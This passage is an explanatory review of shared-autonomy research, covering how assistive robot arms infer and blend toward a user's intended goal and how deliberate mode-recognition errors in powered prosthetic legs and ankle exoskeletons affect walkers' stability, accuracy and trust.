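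The example of the cup and the tissues shows how large the error could be. Suppose the likelihoods of a command towards the cup are 0.6 and 0.3, as before, but the arm is already moving towards the cup and the user just goes along with it half the time. The true likelihoods are then 0.80 and 0.65. After three such commands the device's belief in the cup is 0.89, but it should be only 0.65. If the user always went along with the arm, the commands would carry no information and the belief should stay at 0.5, as it did for the leg whose lifts counted as interventions.

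The remedy has to differ somewhat here, because a device that ignored its user's commands would lose its best source of evidence. A designer could instead record commands while the assistance is running and fit a model of how likely each command is, given both the user's goal and what the arm was doing. Even that model could go out of date. Aronson and Short's participants succeeded slightly more often in the later attempts of each set, so they were probably still changing how they steered when the ten-minute session ended.

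## A robot arm that guesses which object its user is reaching for

An arm that steers towards its best guess saves the user work when the guess is right and gets in the way when it is wrong, so how hard it steers matters a lot. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, tested this with eight students, who moved a robot's arm by moving their own while software tracked their bodies. The robot combined the pose of the student's arm with its own prediction of where to go next. The study is small and fourteen years old, but its formula for combining the two is still in common use. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) treats it as part of the standard method, and Fu and colleagues call it typical.

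### Predicting the goal from a position or from a path

The crudest predictor looks at where the user's hand is now and picks the nearest object. Dragan and Srinivasa call this *amnesic* prediction because it ignores how the hand got there. Their *memory-based* predictor works out how much of a detour the user would be making if each object were the goal:

$$P(G \mid \xi_{S \to U}) \propto P(G)\,\frac{\exp\big(-C(\xi_{S \to U}) - C^*(U \to G)\big)}{\exp\big(-C^*(S \to G)\big)}$$

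$S$ is the starting point, $U$ is the user's current position, and $\xi_{S \to U}$ is the path between them. $C$ is the cost of a path, such as its length, and $C^*$ is the lowest cost of any path between two points. The top of the fraction covers the whole trip to object $G$ by way of $U$, and the bottom covers the direct trip. An object becomes less probable if the user's route would be a wasteful way to reach it.

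Suppose the tissues are 30 cm to the right of the hand's starting point, and the cup is 30 cm to the right and 40 cm forward. After moving 20 cm straight towards the cup, the hand is 24 cm from the tissues and 30 cm from the cup, so the amnesic predictor picks the tissues. The memory-based predictor also counts the distance already travelled. The total for the cup is 50 cm, the same as the direct route, but the total for the tissues is 44 cm instead of 30. If each extra centimetre lowers an object's log-likelihood by 0.1 and the two objects started out equally likely, the memory-based predictor now gives the cup a probability of 0.80.

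Despite its name, the memory-based predictor uses only two points from the hand's path so far, the starting point and the current position $U$. The cost of the path between them is the same for both objects, so it cancels when the program scales the probabilities. A hand that wandered all over the table before reaching $U$ would produce the same belief as one that went straight there.

Dragan and Srinivasa ran both predictors on the movements they had recorded, using squared speed as the cost. The memory-based predictor identified the right object for a significantly larger share of each movement. The goal was always the farther of two objects, which put the amnesic predictor at a disadvantage. They estimated that its success rate would otherwise have been almost 0.5 higher on average, but still lower than the memory-based predictor's.

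Dragan and Srinivasa also looked for cases where the better predictor fails. When one object stands directly behind another, a hand moving straight ahead fits both equally well, and even a slight wobble makes the farther one seem more likely. If the objects are 30 and 50 cm away and the hand has drifted 3 cm sideways after 20 cm, the detour is 0.7 cm for the near object and 0.4 cm for the far one. Some students also moved one joint at a time, which looks inefficient for any goal when movements are scored by length or speed. They conclude that the predictor needs a better model of how people steer.

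### Timid and aggressive help

Once the robot has a predicted goal, it plans a movement towards it and blends that plan with the user's input:

$$(1 - \alpha)\,U + \alpha P$$

Here $U$ is the position the user asks for next, $P$ is the position the robot predicts it should move to next, and $\alpha$ is again the robot's weight, from 0 (no help) to 1 (full control). Dragan and Srinivasa show that many older schemes are special cases of this blend. A force field that pushes the arm away from obstacles is a blend with a constant $\alpha$, and a robot that takes over for the last part of a grasp switches $\alpha$ from 0 to 1.

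They argue that $\alpha$ should depend on how confident the robot is in its prediction. *Timid* arbitration keeps $\alpha$ small even when the robot is confident, while *aggressive* arbitration makes it large even when the robot is unsure. In the experiment, confidence was

$$c = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{d}{D}\right)$$

where $d$ is the distance from the user's arm to the predicted object and $D$ is a cut-off. In the timid mode, $\alpha$ rose with $c$ but levelled off before the robot had full control. In the aggressive mode, the robot took over as soon as $c$ passed a threshold.

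This measure of confidence is not a calibrated probability. With a cut-off of 40 cm, a hand passing 10 cm from the tissues on its way to the cup gives a confidence of 0.75 in the tissues. The measure also suits body tracking better than a joystick. The students' arms determined $d$, so the robot could not raise its confidence by moving. A joystick gives a direction rather than a position, so the program has to calculate $U$ from the robot's current position. Each step the robot took towards the tissues would then raise its confidence in them, much like the powered leg whose own steps registered as evidence of stairs.

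Each student did four tasks in both modes. In the "right" tasks, the researchers told the robot which object was the goal. In the "wrong" tasks, the robot used amnesic prediction, so it headed for the nearer object until the student's arm was closer to the correct one. In the hard tasks, the goal was at the limit of what the student could reach through the interface.

| Task | Faster mode | Mode the students preferred |
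|---|---|---|
| Easy, prediction right | About equal | Divided |
| Hard, prediction right | Aggressive, for every student | Aggressive |
| Easy, prediction wrong | Timid | Timid |
| Hard, prediction wrong | Timid | Timid |

Tasks took about 28 seconds on average. Hard tasks took 22.9 seconds longer than easy ones, and tasks with a wrong prediction took 30.1 seconds longer than tasks with a correct one. Overall, tasks took 19.4 seconds longer with aggressive help than with timid help, but only because the robot was wrong in half the tasks. Dragan and Srinivasa calculate that aggressive help would be faster if the robot were wrong less than 16 per cent of the time.

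That break-even point implies that, in the aggressive mode, a wrong prediction wasted about five times as much time as a right one saved (0.84 divided by 0.16). If the figure held elsewhere, an arm that took over completely at a calibrated belief of 0.8 would be acting too early, since it would be wrong one time in five. But the figure comes from eight students and from mistakes that the researchers designed to be correctable. It also accounts only for time, not for other harm such as a spilled drink.

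The students mostly preferred whichever mode was faster. On easy tasks where the robot predicted correctly, though, some preferred timid help despite it being slightly slower, because they felt more in control. Others followed the aggressive robot's movements without realising that they had lost control, and thought the robot matched their intentions very well. *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, a shorter report by Dragan and Srinivasa on the same experiment, adds that students who had seen the robot make a mistake stopped trusting the aggressive mode, even on tasks where it was right, because they could not tell from its movements whether it was right this time.

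Dragan and Srinivasa think task difficulty may explain why earlier studies had different results. You and Hauser had found that users preferred a fully autonomous mode for a complex planning problem, while Kim and colleagues had found that users preferred manual control for simpler grasping tasks. However, You and Hauser's study also took place in simulation, and the participants in Kim and colleagues' study had spinal cord injuries. People who depend on a robot arm every day may value control for reasons that an experiment on eight students cannot reveal.

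### When the user and the robot disagree

Suppose the arm moves along a single line, with the cup to its left and the tissues to its right. The user's input gives one velocity, $u$, and the robot's prediction gives another, $p$. The arm blends them by moving at $(1 - \alpha)u + \alpha p$. If the user pushes left at full speed while the robot predicts that they want the tissues, then $u = -1$ and $p = +1$.

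| Robot's weight $\alpha$ | Movement of the arm | Push needed to hold the arm still |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.8 | −0.11 |
| 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.7 | +0.4 | −2.33 |

When $\alpha$ is 0.3, the arm goes the user's way at less than half speed. At 0.5 it stops, and at 0.7 it moves towards the tissues while the user pushes as hard as possible in the opposite direction. The last column shows that if the joystick's limit is 1, no push can overrule the robot once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.5.

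The user can then override the robot only by changing its prediction or lowering its confidence in it. When the robot headed for the wrong object, the students in the experiment quickly moved against it, its confidence dropped, and it began to follow them again. Even so, aggressive help based on a wrong prediction carried the largest penalty in the experiment. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that software could detect such conflicts early by checking whether the arm is moving in the direction the robot planned.

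Dragan and Srinivasa also prove that blending can create an *inescapable local minimum*, a position in which the arm stays put whatever the user does, only in two odd cases. In one, the robot opposes every input, with $p = -ku$ for some $k \ge 0$, and sets $\alpha$ to exactly $1/(k+1)$. In the other, the robot's own command is to stay where it is and it has full control, so that $p = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$ for every input.

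The user can therefore end the standstill at 0.5 in the table by easing off to −0.5, but this is not much use because the arm then moves at +0.25, towards the tissues. The theorem guarantees that some input will move the arm, but not that any input will move it where the user wants to go. It also holds when $\alpha = 0.7$, even though every push the joystick permits then moves the arm to the right. Even a robot that ignored its user completely would satisfy the theorem until it reached the tissues and stopped. The theorem does not rule out collisions either.

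### Two safe movements with an unsafe average

Suppose a vase stands between the gripper and the cup. The user steers 20 cm to the left of it, and the robot plans a path 20 cm to the right. Either path is safe alone, but blending them with equal weights sends the arm straight into the vase. If the gripper needs 12 cm of clearance, the blended path is unsafe for every $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.8.

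*Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (Trautman, 2015) makes this objection to shared control for vehicles such as powered wheelchairs. Giving the user and the robot similar weights can cause a crash. Giving the robot much more weight overrides a user whose choice was safe, and giving the user much more weight leaves them with hardly any help. No choice of $\alpha$ solves the problem, because the robot contributes only one plan to the blend. It may have also found a safe path on the left but discarded it for being slightly longer.

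Trautman's alternative keeps all the robot's safe paths and weights each by its quality and by how close it is to what the user seems to be doing. In the vase example, the path on the left would get by far the most weight. He proves that this method gives the same answer as a linear blend if the robot's options form a bell-shaped cluster around one plan. If either the robot or the user has several distinct good options, the blend is generally worse on a combined measure of safety, efficiency and agreement with the user. Trautman notes that he ran no experiments.

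*Assistron* (2026) supports part of his argument. It helps users with a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Such a model can propose quite different actions in the same situation. Participants put a grape in a drawer using plain joystick control, a linear blend, and a method that steers the model towards the user's command as it generates an action. The linear blend could become ineffective when the model's proposals conflicted with the command, while the steering method helped more consistently. This was a single task, and it exposed ineffective help rather than collisions.

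Trautman also objects that some blending methods count the user's input twice, once to choose the robot's plan and again in the blend. Counting it twice is a mistake when estimating what the user wants. But including the input in the blend also gives the user direct control over the arm, which matters most when the robot has chosen the wrong plan. A designer could reasonably accept some statistical inefficiency for that control.

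### Helping before the goal is clear

A blend that depends on confidence gives little help while the robot is unsure, and the robot may be unsure for most of the reach. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, therefore drop the step of choosing a goal. Their robot considers what each action would cost under every goal and weights those costs by its belief:

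$$Q^{\mathrm{HS}}(b, u, a) = \sum_g b(g)\, Q_g(x, u, a)$$

Here $x$ is the arm's position, $u$ is the user's command and $a$ is an action the robot could take. $Q_g$ is the total future cost of taking $a$ now and acting as well as possible afterwards, if the goal is $g$. The robot picks the action with the lowest weighted cost.

Suppose the cup and the tissues are both some way ahead, one slightly to the left and the other slightly to the right. Reaching the object the user wants takes 5 seconds in total if the arm starts by moving towards it, 8 if it starts towards the other object, 5.5 if it starts straight ahead, and 6 if it waits.

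| Action | Expected time, belief in the cup 0.5 | Belief 0.8 | Belief 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move towards the cup | 6.5 | 5.6 | **5.3** |
| Move straight ahead | **5.5** | **5.5** | 5.5 |
| Move towards the tissues | 6.5 | 7.4 | 7.7 |
| Wait | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

When both objects are equally likely, Javdani and colleagues' robot would move straight ahead, since that is useful for both, whereas a robot that needed a confident prediction would wait. Their robot would turn towards the cup only when it put the probability that the user wanted the cup above 0.83. This threshold follows from how long each option would take, so a designer does not have to choose it. If reaching the object with a wrong turn took 20 seconds instead of 8, the threshold would rise to about 0.97.

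The method also differs from averaging the plans for the two objects, although the two approaches agree when the cost is simply the squared distance to the goal, because the expected cost is then lowest at the belief-weighted average of the objects' positions. If a vase stood at that average position, a collision would have a high cost whichever object the user wanted, so the method would steer the robot around it.

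To compute the exact best action, the robot would have to consider everything it might learn later, which is generally intractable. *Hindsight optimisation* avoids this by assuming that all uncertainty about the goal will disappear at the next step. As a result, the robot underestimates how long the reach will take and never acts to gain information. Suppose a small sideways movement would make the user's next command reveal which object they want, but the reach would take 5.6 seconds in total for either object. The robot would always choose to move straight ahead, which it estimates would take 5.5 seconds, even if it then stayed uncertain for much of the reach.

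This probably matters less for a joystick user, who constantly provides new evidence, than for someone whose interface allows only occasional commands. Dragan and Srinivasa had suggested that robots might move in ways meant to distinguish one goal from another. Javdani and colleagues' method can also reinforce its own wrong guesses if the program counts the robot's motion as evidence of the user's goal.

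In a grasping study, ten users finished faster with hindsight optimisation than with a blend, but they felt less in control, and there was a trend towards preferring the blend. Some of Dragan and Srinivasa's students had also preferred control to speed on easy tasks. In a second study by Javdani and colleagues, on feeding, with 23 people, the blend's predictor was not confident for 69 per cent of the time. A method that waits for confidence can therefore leave users without help for much of a task.

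### Escaping from the wrong goal

Once a robot is confident about which object its user wants, it can be hard to redirect. *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions* (Jeon, Losey and Sadigh, 2020) studied this problem on an arm that combines learned joystick commands with assistance weighted by the robot's belief in each possible goal, as Losey and colleagues' arm does. Early in a reach, pushing the joystick left or right selects an object. Once the robot is confident, the same pushes adjust the grasp, for example by tilting the gripper.

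Jeon and colleagues prove that this assistance keeps the arm within a certain distance of the most likely goal. With equal weights for user and robot and full confidence, that distance equals the largest movement the user can command. If two cups are 40 cm apart and the user's strongest push can offset the robot's pull only up to 10 cm from the wrong cup, the arm will stop there. If every push now tilts the gripper, the user can't move the arm away. A few seconds earlier, before the robot became confident, the user could easily have reached the other cup.

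The remedy is a training reward for keeping every goal within reach, which Losey and colleagues also used. It is the second term in the quantity that the neural network minimises:

$$L = \lVert e_a \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_g p(g) \log p(g)$$

The first part is the squared error in reproducing the demonstrated actions. In the second part, $p(g)$ is roughly the share of possible joystick inputs that would move the arm towards goal $g$, given the arm's position and the current belief. The sum is the negative entropy of $p$. It is zero if every input leads to one cup and −0.69 if half the inputs lead to each, so keeping both cups available lowers the total. $\lambda$ sets how much weight this entropy gets relative to accuracy.

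Jeon and colleagues tested the term with simulated users who headed for one coffee cup and switched to the other after 3, 6 or 9 time steps. Users who switched late could get away from the first cup only with the term. It also helped simulated users who started out steering randomly and gradually improved, because they could undo their early mistakes more quickly.

The evidence for the entropy term comes only from simulated users, some of which controlled a real arm. Ten able-bodied students used the system to cut, stab and scoop food, and they finished fastest when it combined learned commands with assistance, but that experiment did not compare versions with and without the term. The term also does not measure how strong the inputs are. It depends on each goal's share of the total, so it stays the same if every input becomes half as effective. A user could have an input that points towards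 the right cup but is too weak to overcome the assistance, as in the conflict at $\alpha = 0.7$.

### Using uncertainty to set the robot's weight

Entropy can also control arbitration while the robot is running. Liu and colleagues give the user more authority when the robot is uncertain. Genua and colleagues do the same, dividing the belief's entropy by its maximum to get a number $\hat H$ between 0 and 1. Their planner then looks for a movement that stays close to the position the operator asked for, with weight $\hat H$, and to the likely goals, with weight $1 - \hat H$. The movement must also keep a minimum distance from obstacles whatever the weights, which addresses Trautman's objection more directly than any choice of $\alpha$ could.

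Their experiment used six possible goals. The next table applies the formula to some beliefs the robot might hold.

| Belief over six items | Operator's weight $\hat H$ | Robot's weight $1 - \hat H$ |
|---|---|---|
| Even over all six | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Even over three, zero for the rest | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Even over two, zero for the rest | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 for one, 0.02 for each of the others | 0.27 | 0.73 |
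| Certain of one | 0.00 | 1.00 |

In the third row, the robot has ruled out four items but has no idea which of the remaining two the operator wants, yet it still receives more weight than the operator. It would head for a point between the two items. This does little harm if they lie in the same direction and the arm is still far away, but it is unhelpful if the arm has almost arrived. Confidence would be only 0.5 if it were based on the probability of the most likely item. The last row is risky in a different way, because the operator's requested position no longer affects where the arm goes. The robot therefore ignores a mistaken command from the operator but acts on its own mistaken belief, which only further evidence from the joystick or the operator's gaze can correct.

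Twenty participants, with an average age of 22, used the system to pick three items from a crowded container in a set order. Genua and colleagues compared the system with two earlier methods. One pulled the arm towards all the items according to their distance. The other left the operator in control until the arm was close to a target specified in advance, then finished the movement itself.

| Method | Time per item | Distance the gripper travelled |
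|---|---|---|
| Entropy sets the robot's weight | 4.40 s | 0.47 m |
| Robot takes over near a specified target | 11.22 s | 0.84 m |
| Assistance weighted by distance to all items | 24.70 s | 2.37 m |

The differences were significant, and operators also used the joystick at least 60 per cent less with the entropy method. The robot reached 90 per cent confidence about which item the operator wanted after an average of 2.6 seconds, so it could start helping well before the arm arrived. The distance-weighted method often pulled the arm towards neighbouring items, which participants described as abrupt and unintuitive.

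Participants' questionnaire answers showed no significant differences between the faster entropy method and the second-best method, which took over near a specified target. On a seven-point scale, they rated their sense of control at 5.65 with the entropy method and 5.80 with the other. The experimenters fixed the order of the objects, so participants had no reason to change their minds about which one to reach for. Genua and colleagues' belief update, unlike Jain and Argall's, has no term for a change of goal, so an operator who switched objects late might have a harder time.

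Genua and colleagues tested their system on a warehouse task at Amazon, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of entropy. Their system inferred the operator's goal from gaze and joystick movements, while neither system they compared it with inferred a goal. They plan to test theirs without gaze. To find out whether entropy is a good way to set how much weight the robot's input gets, they would also need to infer the goal in the same way but replace entropy with a simpler measure, such as the probability of the most likely item.

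## Powered legs and exoskeletons given deliberate errors

A powered leg usually acts on a single predicted activity, and its wearer can't let go of it when the prediction is wrong. Researchers have deliberately introduced errors into powered legs and exoskeletons to find out which mistakes a walker can tolerate.

### From walking mode to knee torque

*Control strategies for active lower extremity prosthetics and orthotics* (Tucker, Olivier and colleagues, 2015) divides the control of a powered leg into three levels. The high level estimates the activity the wearer intends, such as level walking or climbing stairs. The middle level determines where the wearer is in the gait cycle and what the joint should do there. The low level drives the motor to make the joint do this.

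In a powered knee, the middle level often makes the motor imitate a spring and a damper. The torque with which the knee resists bending is

$$\tau = k_i(\theta - \theta_i) + b_i\dot\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the knee angle and $\dot\theta$ is the speed of bending. The stiffness $k_i$, the damping $b_i$ and the equilibrium angle $\theta_i$, at which the spring exerts no torque, depend on the gait phase $i$. Walking has five phases. In *stance flexion* the knee bends slightly to cushion the landing, and in *stance extension* it straightens under the body's weight. It starts to bend again in *pre-swing*, bends further in *swing flexion* to lift the foot, and straightens in *swing extension* for the next landing. The controller moves to the next phase when the ground force or the knee angle reaches a set value.

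Each walking mode has its own set of these numbers. Suppose that in level walking the stiffness is 3 newton-metres per degree and the equilibrium angle is 5 degrees. A knee bent by 15 degrees and momentarily still then resists with a torque of 30 newton-metres. If the device switches to a mode with the same stiffness but an equilibrium angle of 20 degrees, the torque becomes −15 newton-metres, so the motor bends the knee further while the wearer is standing on it.

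A recogniser identifies the locomotion mode. *An Adaptive Classification Strategy for Reliable Locomotion Mode Recognition* (Liu, Zhang and Huang, 2017) describes one that records seven thigh muscles through electrodes on the skin and measures the forces passing through the prosthesis. Every 20 milliseconds, or every 50 when it controls a leg live, it condenses the last 160 milliseconds into a few numbers per signal, such as the average size and how often the signal crosses zero. A classifier trained for the current gait phase then picks one of five modes: level walking, ramp ascent, ramp descent, stair ascent or stair descent. A majority vote over several decisions removes isolated mistakes.

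A *dynamic Bayesian network* makes fuller use of past readings by carrying its probability estimates forward from one decision to the next. The hidden Markov model that Jain and Argall used for robot arms is the simplest example. Suppose the terrain changes between level ground and stairs with a probability of 0.05 at each decision, and the latest readings are nine times as likely on stairs as on level ground. A classifier with no memory and even starting odds would give stairs a probability of 0.90. A network that had just given level walking a probability of 1 would give stairs only 0.32, rising to 0.82 after a second set of such readings. One misleading set would not make the network switch to stairs, but it would also detect real stairs one decision late.

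### Steady steps and transitions

A recogniser is much more likely to make a mistake on a step where the activity changes. Hu, Rouse and Hargrove (2018), in *Fusion of Bilateral Lower-Limb Neuromechanical Signals Improves Prediction of Locomotor Activities*, call an error *transitional* if it happens while the wearer is switching activities and *steady-state* otherwise. They consider transitional errors more likely to injure someone, for instance when the wearer is about to descend a staircase. Steady-state errors are harder to anticipate, and users find them more frustrating.

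A review by Wang, Li and Yu (2026), in *Intelligent prosthetic hips and knees*, covers work published up to 2024 and lists both accuracies for five recognisers.

| Sensors and model | Accuracy on steady steps | Accuracy on transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Muscle signals and motion sensors, dynamic Bayesian network | 99.0% | 87.8% |
| Muscle signals and motion sensors, linear classifier with random forest | 97.8% | 83.9% |
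| Motion sensors only, neural network | 92.2% | 88.8% |
| Camera, neural network (level ground and stairs only) | 98.3% | 97.3% |
| Muscle pressure and motion sensors, neural network | 99.3% | 97.8% |

The studies tested different people on different terrain, so their results do not give a fair ranking of the methods. They do show that overall accuracy can be high even when errors at transitions are common. The dynamic Bayesian network was wrong on 1 per cent of steady steps and 12.2 per cent of transitions. If one step in twenty were a transition, its overall accuracy would be 98.4 per cent. The camera's small gap between steady steps and transitions makes sense because stairs come into view before the foot reaches them. However, Wang and colleagues note that cameras are sensitive to lighting and obstructions, and a staircase in view does not mean that the wearer wants to climb it.

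Accuracy also tends to fall when a recogniser works live. Ahkami, Kristoffersen and Ortiz-Catalan (2025), in *Real-time locomotion mode detection in individuals with transfemoral amputation and osseointegration*, tested five people whose prostheses attach to an implant in the thigh bone. The average error was 5.7 per cent on recordings and 11.6 per cent live, and individual averages ranged from 1.2 to 23 per cent. The scoring may explain some of the increase, because the live figure covers only decisions made around transitions. But Ahkami and colleagues cite a randomised trial of a dynamic Bayesian network in which the error also rose, from 2.9 per cent on recordings to 7.9 per cent live.

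Ahkami and colleagues counted a transition as correctly recognised even if their recogniser detected it up to three gait events (landings or lift-offs of the foot) after the ideal moment to switch. On average, it detected the start of stair climbing 1.07 seconds late, the start of a ramp descent 0.94 seconds late, and the end of a stair descent 0.27 seconds early. These times are approximate because an experimenter marked the transitions by hand, but a powered leg that switched a second late would be in the wrong mode for much of its first stair. None of the participants experienced this, because they wore their own unpowered legs and the recogniser did not control any device.

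### Wrong modes on purpose

Helen Huang's laboratory, then at the University of Rhode Island, ran a pilot experiment in 2012 to find out how a wrong mode affects the person walking. An able-bodied man walked on a treadmill with a powered knee attached to his leg by an adaptor. He had practised with it for 30 hours, and a harness and parallel bars protected him from falls. A computer program replaced the recogniser and kept the knee in walking mode, except when it briefly switched the knee to a wrong mode at chosen moments.

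The program used three false modes (standing, ramp ascent and ramp descent) in each of the five gait phases, for 100, 200 or 300 milliseconds. Each of these 45 combinations had its own trial with at least ten errors, spaced three to five gait cycles apart. The man reported whether he felt stable or unstable. The researchers called an error *critical* if it made him feel unstable. The next table gives the shortest duration at which each error was critical.

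| Gait phase | False standing | False ramp ascent | False ramp descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stance flexion | 200 ms | 200 ms | 200 ms |
| Stance extension | Never | 300 ms | Never |
| Pre-swing | 200 ms | Never | Never |
| Swing flexion | 200 ms | Never | Never |
| Swing extension | Never | Never | Never |

None of the 15 combinations was critical at 100 milliseconds, 5 were critical at 200 and 6 at 300. The man therefore felt stable in 34 of the 45 cases, although the knee was in the wrong mode in all of them.

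The knee's movements suggest why the phase matters so much. When the knee wrongly switched to standing mode in stance flexion, it bent too little and too late to cushion the landing. When it switched to ramp ascent in the same phase, it bent too far and buckled under the man's weight. Switching to standing mode in swing flexion kept the knee too straight as the leg swung forward, which in daily life could make the toes catch the ground. The researchers also plotted an error in swing extension, which hardly changed the knee's path.

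They also calculated how much each error changed the mechanical work done at the knee, which is the torque multiplied by the speed of bending and added up over time. Critical errors generally changed the work more, but no single limit separated them from the harmless ones. In stance flexion, when the leg takes the body's weight, a change of 0.3 joules was critical, which is about the work needed to lift a 100-gram apple by 30 centimetres. In pre-swing, the man still felt stable after a change of about 2 joules. A designer who wanted to limit the work an error can do would therefore need a separate limit for each phase.

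The pilot had only one participant. He knew that errors were coming and wore a harness, so he may have felt safer than someone on a pavement would, or been more alert to small disturbances. The errors occurred only during level walking and lasted at most 300 milliseconds, whereas a missed transition at a staircase can last a whole step.

Huang's group followed the pilot with a larger journal study in 2015. NC State's press release, *Researchers Study Impact of Power Prosthetic Failures on Amputees*, includes the study's abstract. Five able-bodied people and two people with above-knee amputations wore a powered knee that made four types of recognition error. The researchers measured the participants' stability and also asked them about it. As in the pilot, many errors did not disturb walking, and the effect depended on the gait phase and on the change in work.

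The press release adds that people often failed to notice errors that were brief or that came when their weight was off the prosthesis. The second part is a useful rule of thumb, but in the pilot, false standing in swing flexion was critical even though the foot was in the air, presumably because it affected how the leg would come down. Huang proposed limiting the change in mechanical work so that the same number of recognition errors would affect the wearer less.

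### Why a more accurate recogniser can be worse

Recognition accuracy weights every error equally. The comparison below uses two hypothetical recognisers, each making one decision per step for 10,000 steps. The pilot's results determine which of their errors are critical.

| | Recogniser A | Recogniser B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors lasting 100 ms, any phase | 40 | 260 |
| Errors lasting 300 ms in swing extension | 40 | 100 |
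| Errors lasting 300 ms in stance flexion | 120 | 40 |
| All errors | 200 | 400 |
| Accuracy | 98% | 96% |
| Critical errors | 120 | 40 |

Recogniser A makes half as many errors as B but three times as many critical ones. Its wearer would feel unstable about once every 83 steps, compared with once every 250 for B. A regulator or clinician who saw only the accuracies would choose the wrong leg. Better calibration would not solve this, because even with a perfectly calibrated belief of 0.98, we would not know what happens in the other 2 per cent of cases.

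Critical errors are a better measure, but still a rough one. The definition gives a slight wobble the same weight as a near-fall, and people differ in what makes them feel unstable. Measuring rare errors also takes many steps. If a leg makes no critical errors in $n$ steps, and the steps are independent, the true rate is below roughly $3/n$ with 95 per cent confidence. A test of 300 steps without a critical error therefore rules out only rates above 1 in 100. To show that critical errors are rarer than 1 in 10,000 steps, a manufacturer would need about 30,000 steps without one.

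The pilot's results also bear on how often a recogniser should decide. When it controlled a leg, Liu and colleagues' classifier made a new decision every 50 milliseconds, so it had several chances to correct a mistake within 200 milliseconds, the shortest error duration that was critical in the pilot. Ahkami and colleagues' recogniser decides only when the foot lands or lifts off, so a powered leg that relied on it would stay in a wrong mode until the next of these events, usually for longer than 300 milliseconds, the longest error in the pilot. Deciding more often gives a recogniser more chances to be wrong, but it can correct each mistake much sooner.

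A short delay before switching may also be acceptable. Hu and colleagues report that waiting an extra 90 milliseconds before making a prediction has helped reduce error rates in powered prostheses. The pilot's walker tolerated the wrong mode for 100 milliseconds in every phase, which suggests such a delay is safe on level ground. The pilot did not test whether it is also safe on the first step down a staircase.

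### Exoskeletons that miss a step

An ankle exoskeleton pushes the foot down at the end of each step to save the wearer effort. If it fails to push, the wearer still has a working leg, so experimenters can test many more errors at less risk. Stirling, Wu and Peng (2024), in *Measuring Trust for Exoskeleton Systems*, point out that wearers still have to correct the robot's errors with their own bodies, because they can't stand back and work around it. They cite evidence that people can notice timing errors as small as 2.8 per cent of a stride, or about 30 milliseconds in a 1.1-second stride, so wearers can notice errors far too small to destabilise them.

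In *Users Maintain Task Accuracy and Gait Characteristics During Missed Exoskeleton Actuations* (2022), Wu, Baum and colleagues withheld the exoskeleton's push on 32 of 1,900 strides. Fifteen able-bodied people walked on a treadmill and tried to land each step on a target 32 centimetres long. On strides without the push, the ankle extended less, but the walkers kept their step length and accuracy unchanged by swinging the leg forward more from the hip. The hip and knee returned to normal after one more stride, and the ankle within about five. Later errors had the same effects as earlier ones, so Wu and colleagues conclude that the walkers continued to trust the device. But they did not ask the walkers about trust, and people can keep walking normally in a device they have begun to doubt.

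The next experiment used higher error rates. In *Impact of Imperfect Exoskeleton Algorithms on Step Characteristics, Task Performance*, Wu and Stirling had 22 able-bodied people walk in an exoskeleton that omitted its push on 0, 2, 5, 7 or 10 per cent of strides. Everyone experienced each rate twice. Half went from 0 per cent up to 10 and back down, and the other half went from 10 down to 0 and back up.

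These percentages understate how much help the walkers lost. After each miss, the exoskeleton gave only 50 per cent of its normal push on the next stride and 80 per cent on the one after, so each miss removed the equivalent of 1.7 normal pushes. At the 10 per cent rate, if the misses were far enough apart that their effects did not overlap, about 30 per cent of strides had reduced help or none, and the walkers lost 17 per cent of the total help.

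After each trial, participants gave ratings from 1 to 5. The table shows the average ratings and how many of the 22 participants missed the target, meaning that their heels landed on average more than 16 centimetres from its centre.

| Pushes withheld | People off target, first and second time | Predictability | Support for own actions | Would use again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 and 3 | 3.93 | 3.98 | 3.95 |
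| 2% | 6 and 4 | 3.16 | 3.64 | 3.23 |
| 5% | 3 and 3 | 2.66 | 3.43 | 2.82 |
| 7% | 5 and 4 | 2.64 | 3.57 | 2.82 |
| 10% | 3 and 4 | 2.53 | 3.33 | 2.14 |

Step length and width hardly changed, except that people who had started at the high error rates lengthened their steps by 15 per cent when they first reached the 2 per cent rate. Ten people were off target on average in at least one trial, and twenty became less accurate during at least one. But this happened about as often with no errors as with many, so the missed pushes may not have been the cause. Walkers may have tired, or drifted backward on the treadmill as their attention slipped.

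The effect on people's opinions is clearer. Wu and Stirling report that ratings of predictability and future use turned from positive to negative between error rates of 2 and 5 per cent, and suggest that designers use this range to set minimum accuracy. That reading is fair for future use, where a 3 meant "neutral". But on the predictability scale a 3 meant "moderately predictable", so 2.66 is lukewarm rather than negative. Predictability ratings also fell more between 0 and 2 per cent than between 2 and 10, so the first few errors seem to have lowered them most.

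Participants were not very good at judging their own accuracy, and people who believe they are stepping accurately have no reason to correct their steps. Their average self-rating stayed between "moderately" and "very" accurate at every error rate, even though nearly half of them missed the target on average in at least one trial.

### Compensation on steps without errors

Errors can also make people work harder on the steps the exoskeleton gets right. Wu and Stirling (2024), in *Emergent Gait Strategies Defined by Cluster Analysis When Using Imperfect Exoskeleton Algorithms*, examined the same 22 people's muscle activity and joint movements, but only on strides where the exoskeleton gave its normal push. A clustering algorithm sorted each leg's behaviour in each trial into one of five walking strategies. In one, people stayed on target with little extra muscle activity. In three, they stayed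 on target but worked harder at the hip or ankle. In the fifth, they used little extra effort but missed the target.

People whose exoskeleton started without errors used the efficient strategy in 108 of 201 usable recordings (54 per cent), compared with 53 of 190 (28 per cent) for those who started at a 10 per cent error rate. Ten of the eleven people who started at 10 per cent continued to compensate when the rate fell to 0 or 2 per cent. Three of those who started without errors also began to compensate as errors increased, and continued after errors became rare again.

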